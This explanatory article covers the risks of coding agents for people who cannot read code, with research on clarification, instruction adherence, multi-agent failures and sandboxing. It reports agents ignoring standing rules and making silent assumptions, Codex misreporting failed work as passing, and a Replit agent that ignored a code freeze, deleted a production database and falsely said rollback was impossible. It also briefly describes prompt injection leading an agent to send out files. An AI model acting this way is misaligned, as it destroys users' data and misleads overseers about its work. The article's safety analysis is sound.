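# Risks of autonomous coding agents for users who cannot read code

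## Coding agents and the people who use them without programming

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs commands on a computer, reads the results and decides its next step. A chatbot can also write code, but the person has to put that code to use. Because an agent does that work too, people with no training in programming can now request a whole application in ordinary language and get one that runs. Non-technical users are people who direct a coding agent but cannot read or review the code it writes. They end up owning the resulting program and often operating it.

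In a hypothetical example, the manager of a small physiotherapy practice, who has never programmed and takes all bookings by phone, asks a coding agent for a website where patients can book appointments online. She imagines that patients will see the free times, pick one, and leave a name, a phone number and a line about what hurts. Her request is an open-ended task because it does not specify exactly what to build or when the work is finished.

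### From request to running program

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, describes a basic design that most of these tools share. The harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions, permissions and limits, first assembles the text the model will read: the manager's request, any standing instructions, the existing files and the conversation so far. All of it has to fit into the context window, the most text a model can take into account at once. Engineers measure the window in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and AI companies usually charge by the token. When a project outgrows the window, the harness selects the pieces that look relevant and leaves out the rest.

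The model then writes a plan, which might include a calendar page, a form, a place to store appointments and a confirmation email. Next, it writes the code for the first part. To test the code, it writes a command, such as one that installs a ready-made package or starts the program. The model produces only text, so the harness runs the command on a real computer and returns the result as text. For example, the calendar page might crash because the list of appointments does not exist yet. The harness adds the error message to the context window, and the model reads it, changes the code and writes a command to run the program again.

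This repeated cycle of acting, reading the result and acting again is the agent loop. It stops when the model writes a closing message instead of another command, or when a limit on turns, time, retries or spending ends the run, even if the task is unfinished. Jha and colleagues credit the feedback in the loop with letting agents work through long tasks with little human help. But the agent corrects itself using what the computer reports, and the computer doesn't report every fault. A crash produces an error message, but a form that lets two patients take the same slot doesn't, unless somebody has written a test for it. Each turn also starts from the files that earlier turns left behind, including any mistakes in them.

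### The parts of a web application

Patients see the booking site as a page in their browser, with a calendar, buttons and a form. The page runs on their own phone or computer. When a patient presses the button to book, the page sends a message to the server, a program on a computer that is always online. The server applies the rules, such as checking that the slot is still free or that the person cancelling an appointment is the person who made it. It keeps appointments, names, phone numbers and complaints in a database, which is an organised store of records. To open the database, or to send text messages through an outside company, the server needs credentials, which are passwords, keys or access tokens that let a program act on a service. Anyone else who obtains a credential can usually do whatever it allows the server to do.

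Careful developers keep two copies of all this. An agent can break things in the test copy without harm, because the patients in it are made up. Production is the live version, with real users and data. Somebody has to set up this separation, since a website can run without it. A command that clears the database between two tests would delete next week's appointments if it ran in production.

The manager sees only the page in the browser. Code and configuration determine the server's rules, who can read the database, where the credentials are stored, and which copy the agent is working on. She can check that booking works by clicking through a booking, but she can't find out that way whether a stranger could fetch the whole list of patients.

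### How "vibe coding" came to include people who cannot code

The usual name for using coding agents without reading the code, "vibe coding", came from an experienced programmer. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, described the practice in a post on X, which Sarkar and Drosos (2025), in *Vibe coding*, date to 2 February 2025. He wrote that he would "forget that the code even exists". He accepted every change unread, pasted error messages back in without comment, and if that failed, asked for random changes until the problem went away. Karpathy could have read the code himself, and he thought this way of working "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects".

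People soon dropped both conditions. By late March, Fortune (2025) was describing vibe coding to business readers as a way for people who cannot code to make apps and websites. Collins Dictionary chose it as word of the year for 2025, and Jha and colleagues now use it for any software development through natural language, regardless of the amount of human review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, instead keeps the term for people who never look at the code, and proposes "agentic programming" for programmers who let models write everything but still review it. *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025) also defines vibe coding by minimal review, whether or not the person is a professional.

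In the narrower sense, which is more useful here, vibe coding means building software by describing it in ordinary language and accepting the code with little or no inspection. A professional who works this way can still read the code when something breaks, but the clinic manager cannot.

Researchers have so far learned more about professional programmers who use coding agents than about users who cannot read code. Sarkar and Drosos analysed more than eight hours of recorded vibe coding sessions and concluded that expertise still mattered, chiefly for judging code at a glance and knowing when to take over by hand. Everyone they recorded could program, and they had to drop a planned comparison with non-programmers. Fawzy and colleagues collected 518 accounts of vibe coding from 101 blog posts, articles and similar sources. Some described people who had built a product but could not debug it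 when it failed, a group the researchers call a new class of vulnerable software developers. Because the accounts come from people who chose to write online, they show that this group exists but not how large it is.

### App builders, programmers' agents and their users

The manager could use either of two kinds of product. With an app builder, such as Lovable or Replit, the user describes an application and the company supplies nearly everything else. Replit writes the code and provides the cloud computers that run it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Vibe coding startup Replit closes $400M round at $9B valuation* (2026). In a company profile, the research firm Sacra says Lovable's built-in service covers hosting, a database, file storage and login. The other kind is an agent that programmers use in a code editor or a terminal (a window for typed commands), such as Anthropic's Claude Code or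 OpenAI's Codex. These agents can inspect existing code, install packages, run programs and submit changes. The user has to arrange where the finished application will be hosted and who can access its database, or delegate that work.

App builders and coding agents differ more in what surrounds the AI than in the AI itself. Lovable, an app builder, runs on Anthropic's Claude models, among others, according to Anthropic's *Lovable helps anyone create software 20x faster with Claude*. Tech.eu's *Lovable becomes fastest software company ever to reach $100M ARR* (2025) reported that it has been "fully agentic" since the summer of 2025. An app builder now has a coding agent inside it. It saves the manager the work of setting up, but it also makes many choices about her database and hosting that she may never know were choices.

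The companies report very large numbers of projects and users. In *We just raised $400M in Series C funding* (2026), Lovable reported more than 60 million projects between its launch in November 2024 and August 2026, and over 900 million monthly visits to the applications people had built. By November, Verna (2026), who is responsible for growth at the company, reported 1.2 million new projects a week and more than a billion monthly visits in *How did Lovable grow so fast?*. Replit disclosed early in 2026 that it serves more than 50 million users, according to *Replit's Next Billion-Dollar Opportunity* (2026), and its engineers Chávez, Dellaluce and Abdulhussein (2026) mention hundreds of millions of projects in *Inside Replit's New Sandbox Engine, Part 1*.

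None of these figures measures the number of non-technical users. A project may have been abandoned after an afternoon, and Replit dates from 2016, well before vibe coding, so its 50 million users must include many people who program. The Next Web, a technology news site, pointed out that Lovable's data are self-reported and unaudited. Lovable's figures also do not quite agree, since Verna's weekly figure is equivalent to about 170,000 projects a day, while the figure in Anthropic's undated case study is over 200,000. Even a tenth of these totals would be a large number of applications.

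The best available figure on who the builders are again comes from Lovable. *A first look at the build economy* (2026) reports that 80% of builders described their roles as non-technical. Some founders and designers in that group can surely read a little code, so 80% probably overstates the share who cannot. They build online shops, inventory systems, staff platforms and customer databases, among other things, and healthcare is one of the industries represented. Eight in ten builders intend to earn money from what they make. Software like this, or a booking site that collects health complaints from strangers, is well outside the advice in *Vibe Coding*, which recommends the practice for disposable software whose only users are its author or a few close collaborators who understand the risks.

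### Six levels of autonomy

How much the manager has to rely on the agent depends on what it may do without asking her. Jha and colleagues sort these permissions into six levels, partly modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars.

| Level | What the agent does | What the person approves | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, autocomplete | Suggests the next words or lines of code | Every suggestion | The line in progress |
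| L1, guided generation | Writes pieces of code on request | Whether to copy each piece into the project | That piece of code |
| L2, multi-file editing | Reads the project and proposes edits across its files | Each set of changes | The project's code |
| L3, tool-using agent | Runs commands and tests, installs packages, uses outside tools | Single commands or risky steps, while supervising | The user's computer, build server and connected services |
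| L4, autonomous agent | Plans, builds, tests and submits work without step-by-step approval | The finished outcome | Shared systems and production |
| L5, self-directed agent | Starts maintenance and improvements on its own | The policies that govern the agent, and exceptions | Anything those policies allow |

The levels describe a way of using an agent, so the same product can be used at L2 at one time and L4 at another. Jha and colleagues single out two of the increases in level. At L3, the agent begins to carry out actions instead of proposing them, so a flaw can damage a real machine. At L4, the person looks only at the result, so a flaw can reach shared systems before anyone has checked for it. They also rated the worst consequence of 21 kinds of threat at each level. Up to L3, the effects of code that is insecure through carelessness stay inside the project's files, but at L4 all 21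 threats can reach production. These ratings are the researchers' judgement of how bad the consequences could be, not how often they occur.

Companies already sell the upper levels to the public. Replit (2026) offers a product called Missions, in which customers define an outcome and a budget, and a swarm of agents plans, builds and tests to achieve that outcome. In the company's own trial, the agents built a monitoring system in two days within a $3,000 budget. Lovable plans for its product to do more work without waiting for a prompt, which would bring it closer to L5.

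A non-technical user loses some protection in the move from L3 to L4. At L3 the tool keeps asking the manager whether it may run a command, and she usually presses yes without knowing what the command does. Programmers also stop looking closely when the requests come too often, a problem that Jha and colleagues discuss as approval fatigue. But anyone can understand a few of the requests, such as one to delete every record in the database, and even when she approves blindly, the pause gives her a chance to ask what is going on. At L4 the tool no longer stops for her approval, so she has only the final inspection.

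The final inspection is a strong check when a programmer does it. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, watched 13 experienced developers work with agents and surveyed 99 more. All 13 kept some control over how the agent built the software, and nine of them reviewed every change it made. Three others were working in unfamiliar territory and did not always read the code, so their position was closest to the manager's. Yet they still made checks that the manager could not. Two turned down packages that the agent proposed installing, and the third tracked down faulty code with a debugger, a tool for following a program step by step. The study is small and dates from August to October 2025, and developers may check less closely now that agents have improved.

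At L4, a person might also approve either a pull request, which is a bundle of proposed changes that waits until somebody accepts it, or a deployed application, which is already live. A programmer often gets the pull request, while the manager, working in an app builder, is likely to get the application and inspect only the page in her browser. When she approves the page, she also approves the server, the database and the handling of credentials without seeing them.

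Her booking site could then go wrong in three ways that she would struggle to notice. First, the agent may keep repairing the confirmation email indefinitely, at her expense, because nobody has defined what counts as finished. Second, errors may accumulate. For example, the agent may assume early on that every appointment lasts half an hour, and build the calendar, reminders and invoices on that assumption before the first hour-long assessment exposes it. Third, the code may contain a vulnerability, a fault that lets someone read, change or do what they should not be able to. The site might take bookings correctly while exposing patients' details to anyone who knows where to look. Jha and colleagues cite an audit of 200 vibe-coded applications that found at least one vulnerability in more than 90% of them.

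## Defining the task, the stopping point and the agents' roles

A coding agent can start work from a request for "a website where patients can book appointments online", but the request leaves open almost everything the clinic will later care about. The agent could make the appointments visible to the manager alone, to every physiotherapist, or to anyone who knows the page's address. If two patients try to book the same nine o'clock slot, the server could refuse the later booking or accept both. The agent also has to decide when it has finished. A page that loads and accepts one test booking fits the wording of the request, so one agent may stop there while another goes on to add patient accounts, online payment and a newsletter.

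A freelance developer would probably ring the manager and ask. Several research groups have measured whether coding agents do the same.

### Asking or guessing

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to her situation. Its 100 tasks are based on real jobs from Upwork, a freelance marketplace, that each paid at least $4,000. A coding agent received an incomplete request and could question a second AI model, which played the client and had the full requirements. Once the agent stopped asking questions, it had to build the software without further help, and it passed a task only if the software passed every hidden test. The best of nine models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 67 tasks, and the weakest passed 39.

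For two of the weaker models, the researchers also varied how much the agent could find out:

| Model | No questions allowed | After questioning the client | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Most of the failures in the "no questions" column came from missing information, since the same models could do most of the tasks once they had it. The danger is somewhat smaller than the 6% suggests, because the missing details included how the tests would start the program and what form its output should take. No agent could guess these details, and a clinic manager would accept many designs that an automatic test would reject.

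The agents in that experiment were told to clarify the request before starting. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. They took 300 tasks, half of them changes to existing software and half database queries, and removed or made vague three to five pieces of information in each. One query asked for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could question a simulated human at any point. Given all the information and three attempts at each task, four models from early 2026 solved 67% to 91% of the tasks. When they had to notice the gaps themselves, they solved 1% to 39%.

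Claude Opus 4.6 had the best results, solving 39% of the database queries and 9% of the software tasks. GPT-5.4 asked about only 27% of the gaps in the software tasks. Agents typically filled a gap with a plausible assumption and carried on without mentioning it. Commercial agents can ask questions (Claude Code has a tool for it), but they seldom do so at the right moment. The researchers deliberately made the test hard by discarding any task that models could often solve without asking, and newer models have since replaced all four that were tested. When the researchers trained a smaller model by rewarding well-aimed questions, it asked better ones and solved more tasks.

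An agent can't ask everything at the start, because some questions only come up once the work has begun. For example, it may not discover that two physiotherapists share a treatment room until it lays out the calendar. When Claude Opus 4.6 saw only the text of the database tasks, it found 11% of the gaps, compared with 61% when it also had access to the database. But Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, found that a question about the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10% of the way through a run, while a question about the input data stayed useful until about halfway. They also found that asking past the midpoint led to worse results than never asking.

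Having the model ask more questions does not solve the problem either. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) reports that models struggle to tell a vague request from a complete one, although interaction with the user improved performance by up to 74% when the request was vague. An older method, ClarifyGPT, has the model draft several versions of a program and asks the user about differences in how they behave. According to *CONTRA* (2026), this produces many unnecessary questions, while models left to their own judgement miss necessary ones. A manager who gets twenty trivial questions will probably answer an important one, such as a question about patient privacy, just as carelessly.

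The simulated humans in these experiments also always knew the answer. The manager can say whether patients should see each other's names, but she would not understand a question about database access rules. Users like her most need an agent to ask questions, yet they are unlikely to volunteer much information. In the survey reported in *From Prompting to Verification* (2026), non-developers reported giving the AI less context, and letting it lead more, than novice or professional programmers did.

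She could also let the agent guess and then say what is wrong with the result. *Asuka-Bench* (Wang, Sun et al., 2026) tested this approach on 50 web projects. An agent built each site from a vague request, a second AI model clicked through it, and a third turned the failures into written feedback. The first version scored 9 to 18 percentage points lower than the same model's single attempt from a full specification. By the third round, every model in that comparison scored higher than it had with the full specification. The best model finished only 52% of the projects within three rounds, though Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the strongest, finished all of them when given eight rounds.

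That is encouraging for faults a user can see. But the feedback came from a tireless tester working through a hidden list of requirements. The sites also ran on simulated data with no server, so nobody tested whether a stranger could fetch the appointments.

### Acceptance criteria, plans and small stages

Acceptance criteria are checkable conditions that a finished program has to meet. Wang and colleagues wrote theirs in ordinary language. One requires a shop to show an error message when a customer orders more than it has in stock. For the clinic, a similar criterion would be that when two patients choose the same slot, one gets a confirmation and the other is told that the slot has gone. The list also provides the missing stopping point, because the work is finished when every condition holds, regardless of how the model rates its own progress. In *Asuka-Bench*, the failures that remained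 after three rounds were mostly in how features behaved and how they handled bad input. The buttons and pages were usually there, so a user who only glanced at the screen would have missed the problem.

The jump from 49% to 75% in *SWE-Clar* suggests how much a complete written task helps, at least when professionals have prepared it. Evidence that a non-programmer can write one is thinner. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) describes a non-programmer who wrote a specification for an app to manage school trips, had Google's tool build it, tested it and got the bugs corrected. She succeeded, though the tool was "still making significant mistakes". She had also completed an online course and built more than 20 practice pieces. This is a single case, and failed attempts are rarely published.

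Another published measure is to make the agent write a plan and wait for approval before it writes any code. Huang and colleagues watched experienced developers rely on staged plans, detailed prompts and continuous supervision. The manager can also read a plan written in ordinary language. If it includes the line "anyone with the link can view the calendar", she can object before the agent builds anything on that decision.

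The experiment by Li and colleagues offers some indirect support. After the questioning phase, they had each agent explain what the client wanted, in a separate run that could not influence the code. When an agent explained a requirement correctly, its code passed the matching tests 86% to 91% of the time, depending on the model. When the explanation was wrong, the code passed 34% to 68% of the time. An agent's account of what it will build is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to what it builds. For 6% to 8% of all requirements, the explanation was correct but the code failed, and approving a plan does not prevent such failures.

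Building in small stages gives the manager more chances to check the work, but it also gives the agent more chances to undo earlier work. Vir, Chilton and colleagues (2026), in *FlowCheck*, generated four applications in four scripted stages with Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3 and the app builder Lovable. One application, similar to a booking site, was a scheduler for workshop speakers. It started with a rule that a speaker could occupy only one slot. A later request allowed several speakers to share a slot, and the original rule disappeared in all three versions, though nobody had asked for that. The scheduler kept working normally. If the manager asked for group classes in the third week, she could similarly lose the protection against double bookings that she had checked in the first.

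### Standing instruction files

Programmers try to keep such rules in force by writing them into a file, usually AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness adds to the context window at the start of every session. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) reports that more than 40,000 open-source projects use AGENTS.md. According to *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), the median set of instructions is 818 words long, and 98% of the sets contain at least one rule. The format includes no check that the agent has followed the rules, so a user without other checks may never notice when it breaks one.

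Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, measured how often agents followed the rules in instruction files from real projects. They gathered 621 versions of these files from 268 projects, along with 6,541 sets of code changes that agents had made while the files were in place. They then had a model write small scripts to test whether the changes obeyed each rule, and could check 2,053 rules this way. On average, agents complied 59.8% of the time, but they followed 54% of the rules in every change checked and 37% in none. They complied less with rules about testing (49%) and the overall structure of the program (38%) than with rules about details of the code (64%).

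These numbers are rough. Half of the rules applied to three changes or fewer, and a quarter to only one, which pushes results towards all or nothing. When the researchers read a sample of the scripts, about three in ten did not test the rule properly. The finished code also can't show whether the agent followed some rules, such as one telling it to run a certain check before finishing. The researchers could measure only 18 security rules, too few to judge.

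*Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled experiment on a single rule. The researchers added a harmless rule to the instruction files of 86 tasks, telling the agent to put a short marker comment under the first line of every function it wrote or changed. They phrased the rule in four ways, ran each task three times and counted a session as compliant only if every such function had its marker.

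| Wording of the rule | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Coder-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 78.0% | 71.6% | 6.7% | 1.3% |
| Order with a reason | 77.2% | 49.4% | 20.4% | 0.8% |
| Condition ("If you add…") | 64.2% | 35.6% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Prohibition ("Never add…") | 70.7% | 17.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

The two Claude models ran in Claude Code and the other two in a different harness, so part of the gap between the pairs may come from the harness. Within each pair the conditions were the same, and the choice of model still made a large difference. A user who has never programmed is likely to write rules as prohibitions, such as "never show one patient's details to another", and prohibitions worked worst with Claude Sonnet 5. A model might well follow a rule about patients more reliably than one about marker comments, but the experiment can't show whether it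 would, and it tried only one sentence for each style. Tsuchida and colleagues also cite work in which rephrasing a request changed how often models wrote vulnerable code.

An agent can also cause problems by obeying a rule. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave four coding agents a one-page rules file and a series of small programming tasks. One rule required idempotency keys, which are codes that let a server recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. The two rules unintentionally conflicted on these tasks. Three agents followed the task. The fourth, OpenAI's Codex, added the keys, and its score on Dhuri's hidden tests fell from 99.0% without the file to 67.7% with it. The rule was sensible in itself, since on a booking site an idempotency key stops a patient from making two bookings by pressing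 the button twice. A non-technical user who copies a respected rules file into her project is unlikely to notice such a conflict.

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) found that agents followed instruction files well and tested their work more thoroughly as a result, but did not complete significantly more tasks. This seems more favourable than the 59.8%, but the studies measured different things. Voria and colleagues describe that earlier experiment as tracking which tools agents used, and agents readily use a tool that the file names. They are less reliable at following rules about how the whole program should fit together.

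### Giving agents roles

The harness can also split a job among several agents. Usually, a planner breaks the request into tasks, a coder writes the program, a tester runs it, and a reviewer reads the code and sends back objections. Often the same model fills every role, with different instructions for each. A role definition states what an agent may do and what it must hand over. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) gives the usual reason for dividing the work, that each agent can concentrate on one part of it. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), a literature review, adds that developers use such systems to manage complexity that a single model handles badly.

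The idea became popular in 2023. CAMEL, from researchers at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, paired two copies of a chat model. One played a user who gave instructions, and the other played an assistant who carried them out. The researchers told the models never to swap roles, but the assistant sometimes began instructing the user. In other conversations, the pair repeatedly thanked each other or said goodbye without making progress on the task. The researchers had to cap the number of messages.

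MetaGPT, published a few months later, was modelled on a software company, with agents acting as product manager, architect, project manager, engineer and tester. The agents passed each other written documents, such as requirements and designs, which gave them less opportunity for aimless chat. ChatDev's agents still held conversations, but they talked in pairs and in phases that ran from design through coding to testing.

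CAMEL's problem with swapped roles arises because, like most systems, it states each role as a sentence in the prompt. If the harness gives a reviewer a file-editing tool, the reviewer can use it even if its instructions forbid editing. If the harness withholds the tool, the reviewer can propose changes but not make them. In Dhuri's experiment, a filter outside the model blocked every forbidden request that reached it, with or without a rules file. Jha and colleagues found that most published defences for vibe coding still rely on the model's judgement. *Maat* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which fixed rules outside the models check each handover, including whether an agent has stayed within its declared role. By the paper's own account, the public evidence for that check is limited.

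"The reviewer agent cannot touch the database" may mean that the system blocks the agent's access, or only that the agent has been told not to use the database. The product's screen will probably look the same to the manager in both cases.

### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why teams of agents often did barely better than one agent on popular benchmarks. They collected traces, which are full records of what the agents wrote and did, from seven widely used systems. Working with human experts, they analysed 150 traces and sorted the failures into 14 types, in three groups: faults in how the system is set up, misunderstandings between agents, and faults in checking the result. The conference version of the paper comes with more than 1,600 traces labelled in this way.

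Several of the types could occur on the booking site. A reviewer agent disobeys its role if it starts rewriting the calendar. An agent repeats a step if it installs the same package for the fourth time although nothing has changed. It misses a stopping condition if it keeps polishing the confirmation email after the email works. Another type is failing to ask for clarification, so adding more agents does not solve the problem of a vague request. The planner may guess what the user meant, and every other agent then treats the guess as a requirement.

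*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which applies the taxonomy to agents that investigate problems rather than write software, lists it with rates of 15.7% for repeated steps, 12.4% for missed stopping conditions, 11.8% for disobeying the task, 6.8% for failing to ask and 1.5% for disobeying a role. On these figures, the role swapping seen in CAMEL is now a minor problem compared with repeating steps or failing to recognize when to stop. The decimals deserve little weight, since *Maat* notes that the percentages for individual types changed between revisions of the taxonomy.

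Repeated steps alone are a poor sign that a run has gone wrong. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones. Some repetition seems to be part of exploring a problem.

The taxonomy also reflects earlier systems, in which the agents shared a workspace and a coordinator. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) studies agents that each keep their own context. Repeated steps and restarted conversations, as the older taxonomy defines them, do not arise in these systems, but other failures do, such as an agent delegating work and never integrating the results.

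*XAGEN* (Wang, Koh and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem with running such teams that the categories do not quite capture. It reports interviews with 12 practitioners at a multinational company, including two subject experts with little knowledge of AI. One participant said the agents would "basically keep doing it, even though nothing went right". Both developers and subject experts complained that they could not interrupt a team once it had started, and one of them sometimes waited ten minutes just to check a fix. The clinic manager will not find this easier than the study's seven developers and two research scientists did.

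### One agent or several

*An Evaluation of Role-Based Multi-Agent Code Generation on Repository-Scale Problems* (Donato, Hagar-Dent and colleagues, 2026) compared a team of agents with a single model. The researchers wrote specifications for 12 existing Java projects and had GPT-5 build each project from its specification in three ways: alone in one pass, as a planner with several coders, and as the same team with an assessor. The assessor compared the code with the specification and sent the planner a list of what was missing, up to ten times.

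| Arrangement | Required behaviour represented in the code | Code units that compile | Cost per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 61% | 31% | $0.20 to $0.28 |
| Planner and coders | 55% | 22% | $0.71 to $1.40 |
| Planner, coders and assessor | 78% | 40% | $0.56 to $1.05 |

Planning and dividing the work did not help by themselves. The team without an assessor cost more than the single model and covered less of the required behaviour. With an assessor, the team did clearly better, at roughly three to four times the single model's cost. On the smallest projects, however, the single model scored 94% and the full team 86%. A booking site for one clinic may be closer to those projects than to the large ones.

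The experiment has two weaknesses. First, "represented" means that AI judges recognised the behaviour in the text of the code, which does not show that it works. The low compile rates show that much of the code would not run, partly because no agent in the team ever tried running it, whereas a current coding agent would. Second, the single model had only one attempt, so some of the team's advantage may come from repeated corrections rather than the division into roles. A single agent that rereads its own work might have gained as much.

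A comparison on office tasks suggests a smaller benefit. In *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), a single agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded at 72.7% of the tasks, at a cost of $0.56 per task. A planner paired with an executor succeeded at 74.8%, but cost 43% more, at $0.80 per task. In a second comparison, where the single agent did better than in the first, the two arrangements performed almost equally, at 78.7% and 78.8%, and the planner and executor again cost more. On the evidence so far, a user gives up little by choosing a product with one agent, provided that something checks the result.

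### Reviewers that share the coder's model

The improvement Donato and colleagues got from an assessor is the best argument for a separate reviewer. A reviewer starts with a clean context window, without the reasoning that led the coder to assume half-hour appointments, so it may flag that assumption. But a reviewer that runs on the same model as the coder was trained on the same data and tends to misinterpret the same things.

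A second reviewer helps only if it catches faults that the first one misses. Suppose the coder leaves 100 faults in a program and each reviewer overlooks one in five on average. If the reviewers' oversights are independent, an average of four faults remain after both reviews. If the second reviewer overlooks exactly the same faults as the first, 20 remain, and the manager has paid for a second review that found nothing new.

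Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, probably closer to one end or the other depending on the kind of fault. In 6% to 8% of the requirements studied by Li and colleagues, an agent explained the requirement correctly but its code failed. A reviewer running on the same model has a fair chance of noticing such a slip when it compares the code with the requirement. Of the requirements that the client disclosed during the conversation, the agent got 3% to 6% wrong when questioned, even though the client had disclosed them fully. A second copy of the model reading the same conversation may well misunderstand them the same way.

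In 11 of the 36 work steps with the rules file in Dhuri's experiment, Codex reported that the task was complete and all tests passed, but its work failed more than half of Dhuri's hidden tests. Codex's own tests had indeed passed. It had decided that the task required idempotency keys and had written both the program and the tests on that assumption. Codex was checking its own work, but a separate reviewer who read the task the same way would also have approved it. The 11 steps came from only four projects, and the hidden tests were based on Dhuri's own interpretation of the task.

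The little evidence there is does not favour using another company's model as the reviewer. Vir and colleagues planted 30 faults in four applications that Claude Code had written, and asked three models to find them. Claude Opus 4.7, reviewing code from its own family, found at most 26, and DeepSeek V3 and Gemini Pro did no better. A program that ran fixed checks, comparing the code with explicit statements of what each button should do, found all 30. Because the researchers planted the faults, the results are weak evidence about mistakes that a model makes and then fails to recognise. The comparison also favours the program, because it was given the intended behaviour.

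Adding more specialised reviewers does not appear to help much either. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (Li, Dam and Ahmed, 2026) compared teams of reviewers, each responsible for a different aspect of quality, with a single reviewing agent. The single agent's review comments and corrections were comparable, and sometimes better. The better checks in these experiments all drew on a source outside the code. Donato's assessor used the specification, the fixed checks of Vir and colleagues were based on stated expectations, and Dhuri wrote his hidden tests from the task text before any agent ran. The manager cannot review the code, but she is the only person who knows whether two patients may share a slot.

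## Limiting what the agent can reach and change

Agents often break rules that are only written instructions, so users also need limits outside the model, such as a password the agent does not have or a folder the operating system will not let it change. Non-technical users depend on these limits more than programmers do because they are less likely to recognise a dangerous command in time. In the best-known accident with an app builder, the user had given the agent many instructions, but almost nothing enforced them.

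### The Replit incident of July 2025

Jason Lemkin founded SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. By SaaStr's account, he spent nine days and more than 100 hours building an application on Replit without a developer. During that time he ordered a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing, and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no switch to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text in the conversation, and the agent kept changing the code.

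The preview and live versions of Lemkin's application used the same database, although he had also assumed that the preview had its own data. After some of its queries returned no results, the agent ran commands that wiped the records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reported that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked and ignored an order to wait for human approval. A model can write a fluent confession without reliable information about what caused its behaviour, so this one is weak evidence of why the agent wiped the records.

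The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data because every version of the database was gone. This was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that included database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that kind of documentation.

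Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced separate test and production databases, better rollback, and a planning mode in which users can talk to the agent without risk to the code. The separate databases would have prevented the loss, because the agent could have deleted only test records. Planning mode would have helped only while Lemkin stayed in it, and SaaStr complained that it still was not a real freeze.

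The separation of development and production databases began as a beta feature, and older projects took longer to change, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Replit's *Development and production databases* still explains how to tell whether a published application uses one database for both.

### How a sandbox works

A sandbox is an environment that restricts which files, networks and services a running program can reach. Suppose the agent building the booking site tries to delete old test files, but its command names the wrong folder. Without a sandbox, the command runs with the manager's permissions and can delete anything she could, including her invoices. In a sandbox, the operating system checks each attempted change against a list of permitted folders and blocks this deletion. The model gets an error message and has to try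 something else.

A sandbox can also limit which sites an agent can reach. Claude Code's sandbox sends internet traffic through a proxy, a go-between program outside the sandbox that checks each destination against a list of approved sites. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* argues that an effective sandbox must limit access to both files and the network. An agent that can read private files and connect to any site could send those files to a stranger. This might happen through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. OpenAI applies similar limits to its own staff's use of Codex, allowing expected destinations, blocking listed ones, and requiring approval for unfamiliar sites.

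Developers build sandboxes in three main ways:

- Operating-system restrictions leave the agent's commands on the user's ordinary computer, among her ordinary files, and refuse whatever the rules do not allow.
- A container gives a program its own set of files and settings. The manager's documents are absent unless somebody connects the folder that holds them. The container still shares the core of the computer's operating system with other programs.
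- A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system. It shares less with the real computer than a container does, but takes more memory and more work to set up.

These methods also differ in how much of the agent they enclose. Claude Code's built-in sandbox applies operating-system restrictions only to shell commands, the typed instructions that start programs and manipulate files. Permission rules control the separate tools that Claude Code uses to read and edit files. Anthropic advises users who want a single boundary around everything to run the whole program inside a container or a similar enclosure.

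A boundary protects only what is outside it. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can use any files, credentials and network connections in its environment. If the manager keeps the only copy of her patient list in the project folder, the agent can delete it even when the sandbox works perfectly.

### Default settings and the choices left to the user

Users who do not know what a sandbox is are unlikely to look for the setting, so their protection depends largely on the defaults. The table compares two agents made for programmers, as well as the app builder Replit and the hosting company Railway. Railway is not a full app builder, but it has an agent in its dashboard, and many of its customers now come to it through coding agents.

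| Product | Limits in place by default | What the agent can still do | What the user has to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An automated check of risky actions on most paid plans; sandbox off | Run commands that pass the check with the user's own rights | Whether to turn on the sandbox; where databases and backups go |
| Codex | Sandbox on; network off; changes only inside the workspace | Change or delete most files in the workspace | Whether to allow exceptions or full access; where databases and backups go |
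| Replit | Separate databases; no changes to production data by the agent; seven days of recoverable history | Read production data; prepare structural changes that take effect on publishing | Whether to approve those changes; whether to add daily backups |
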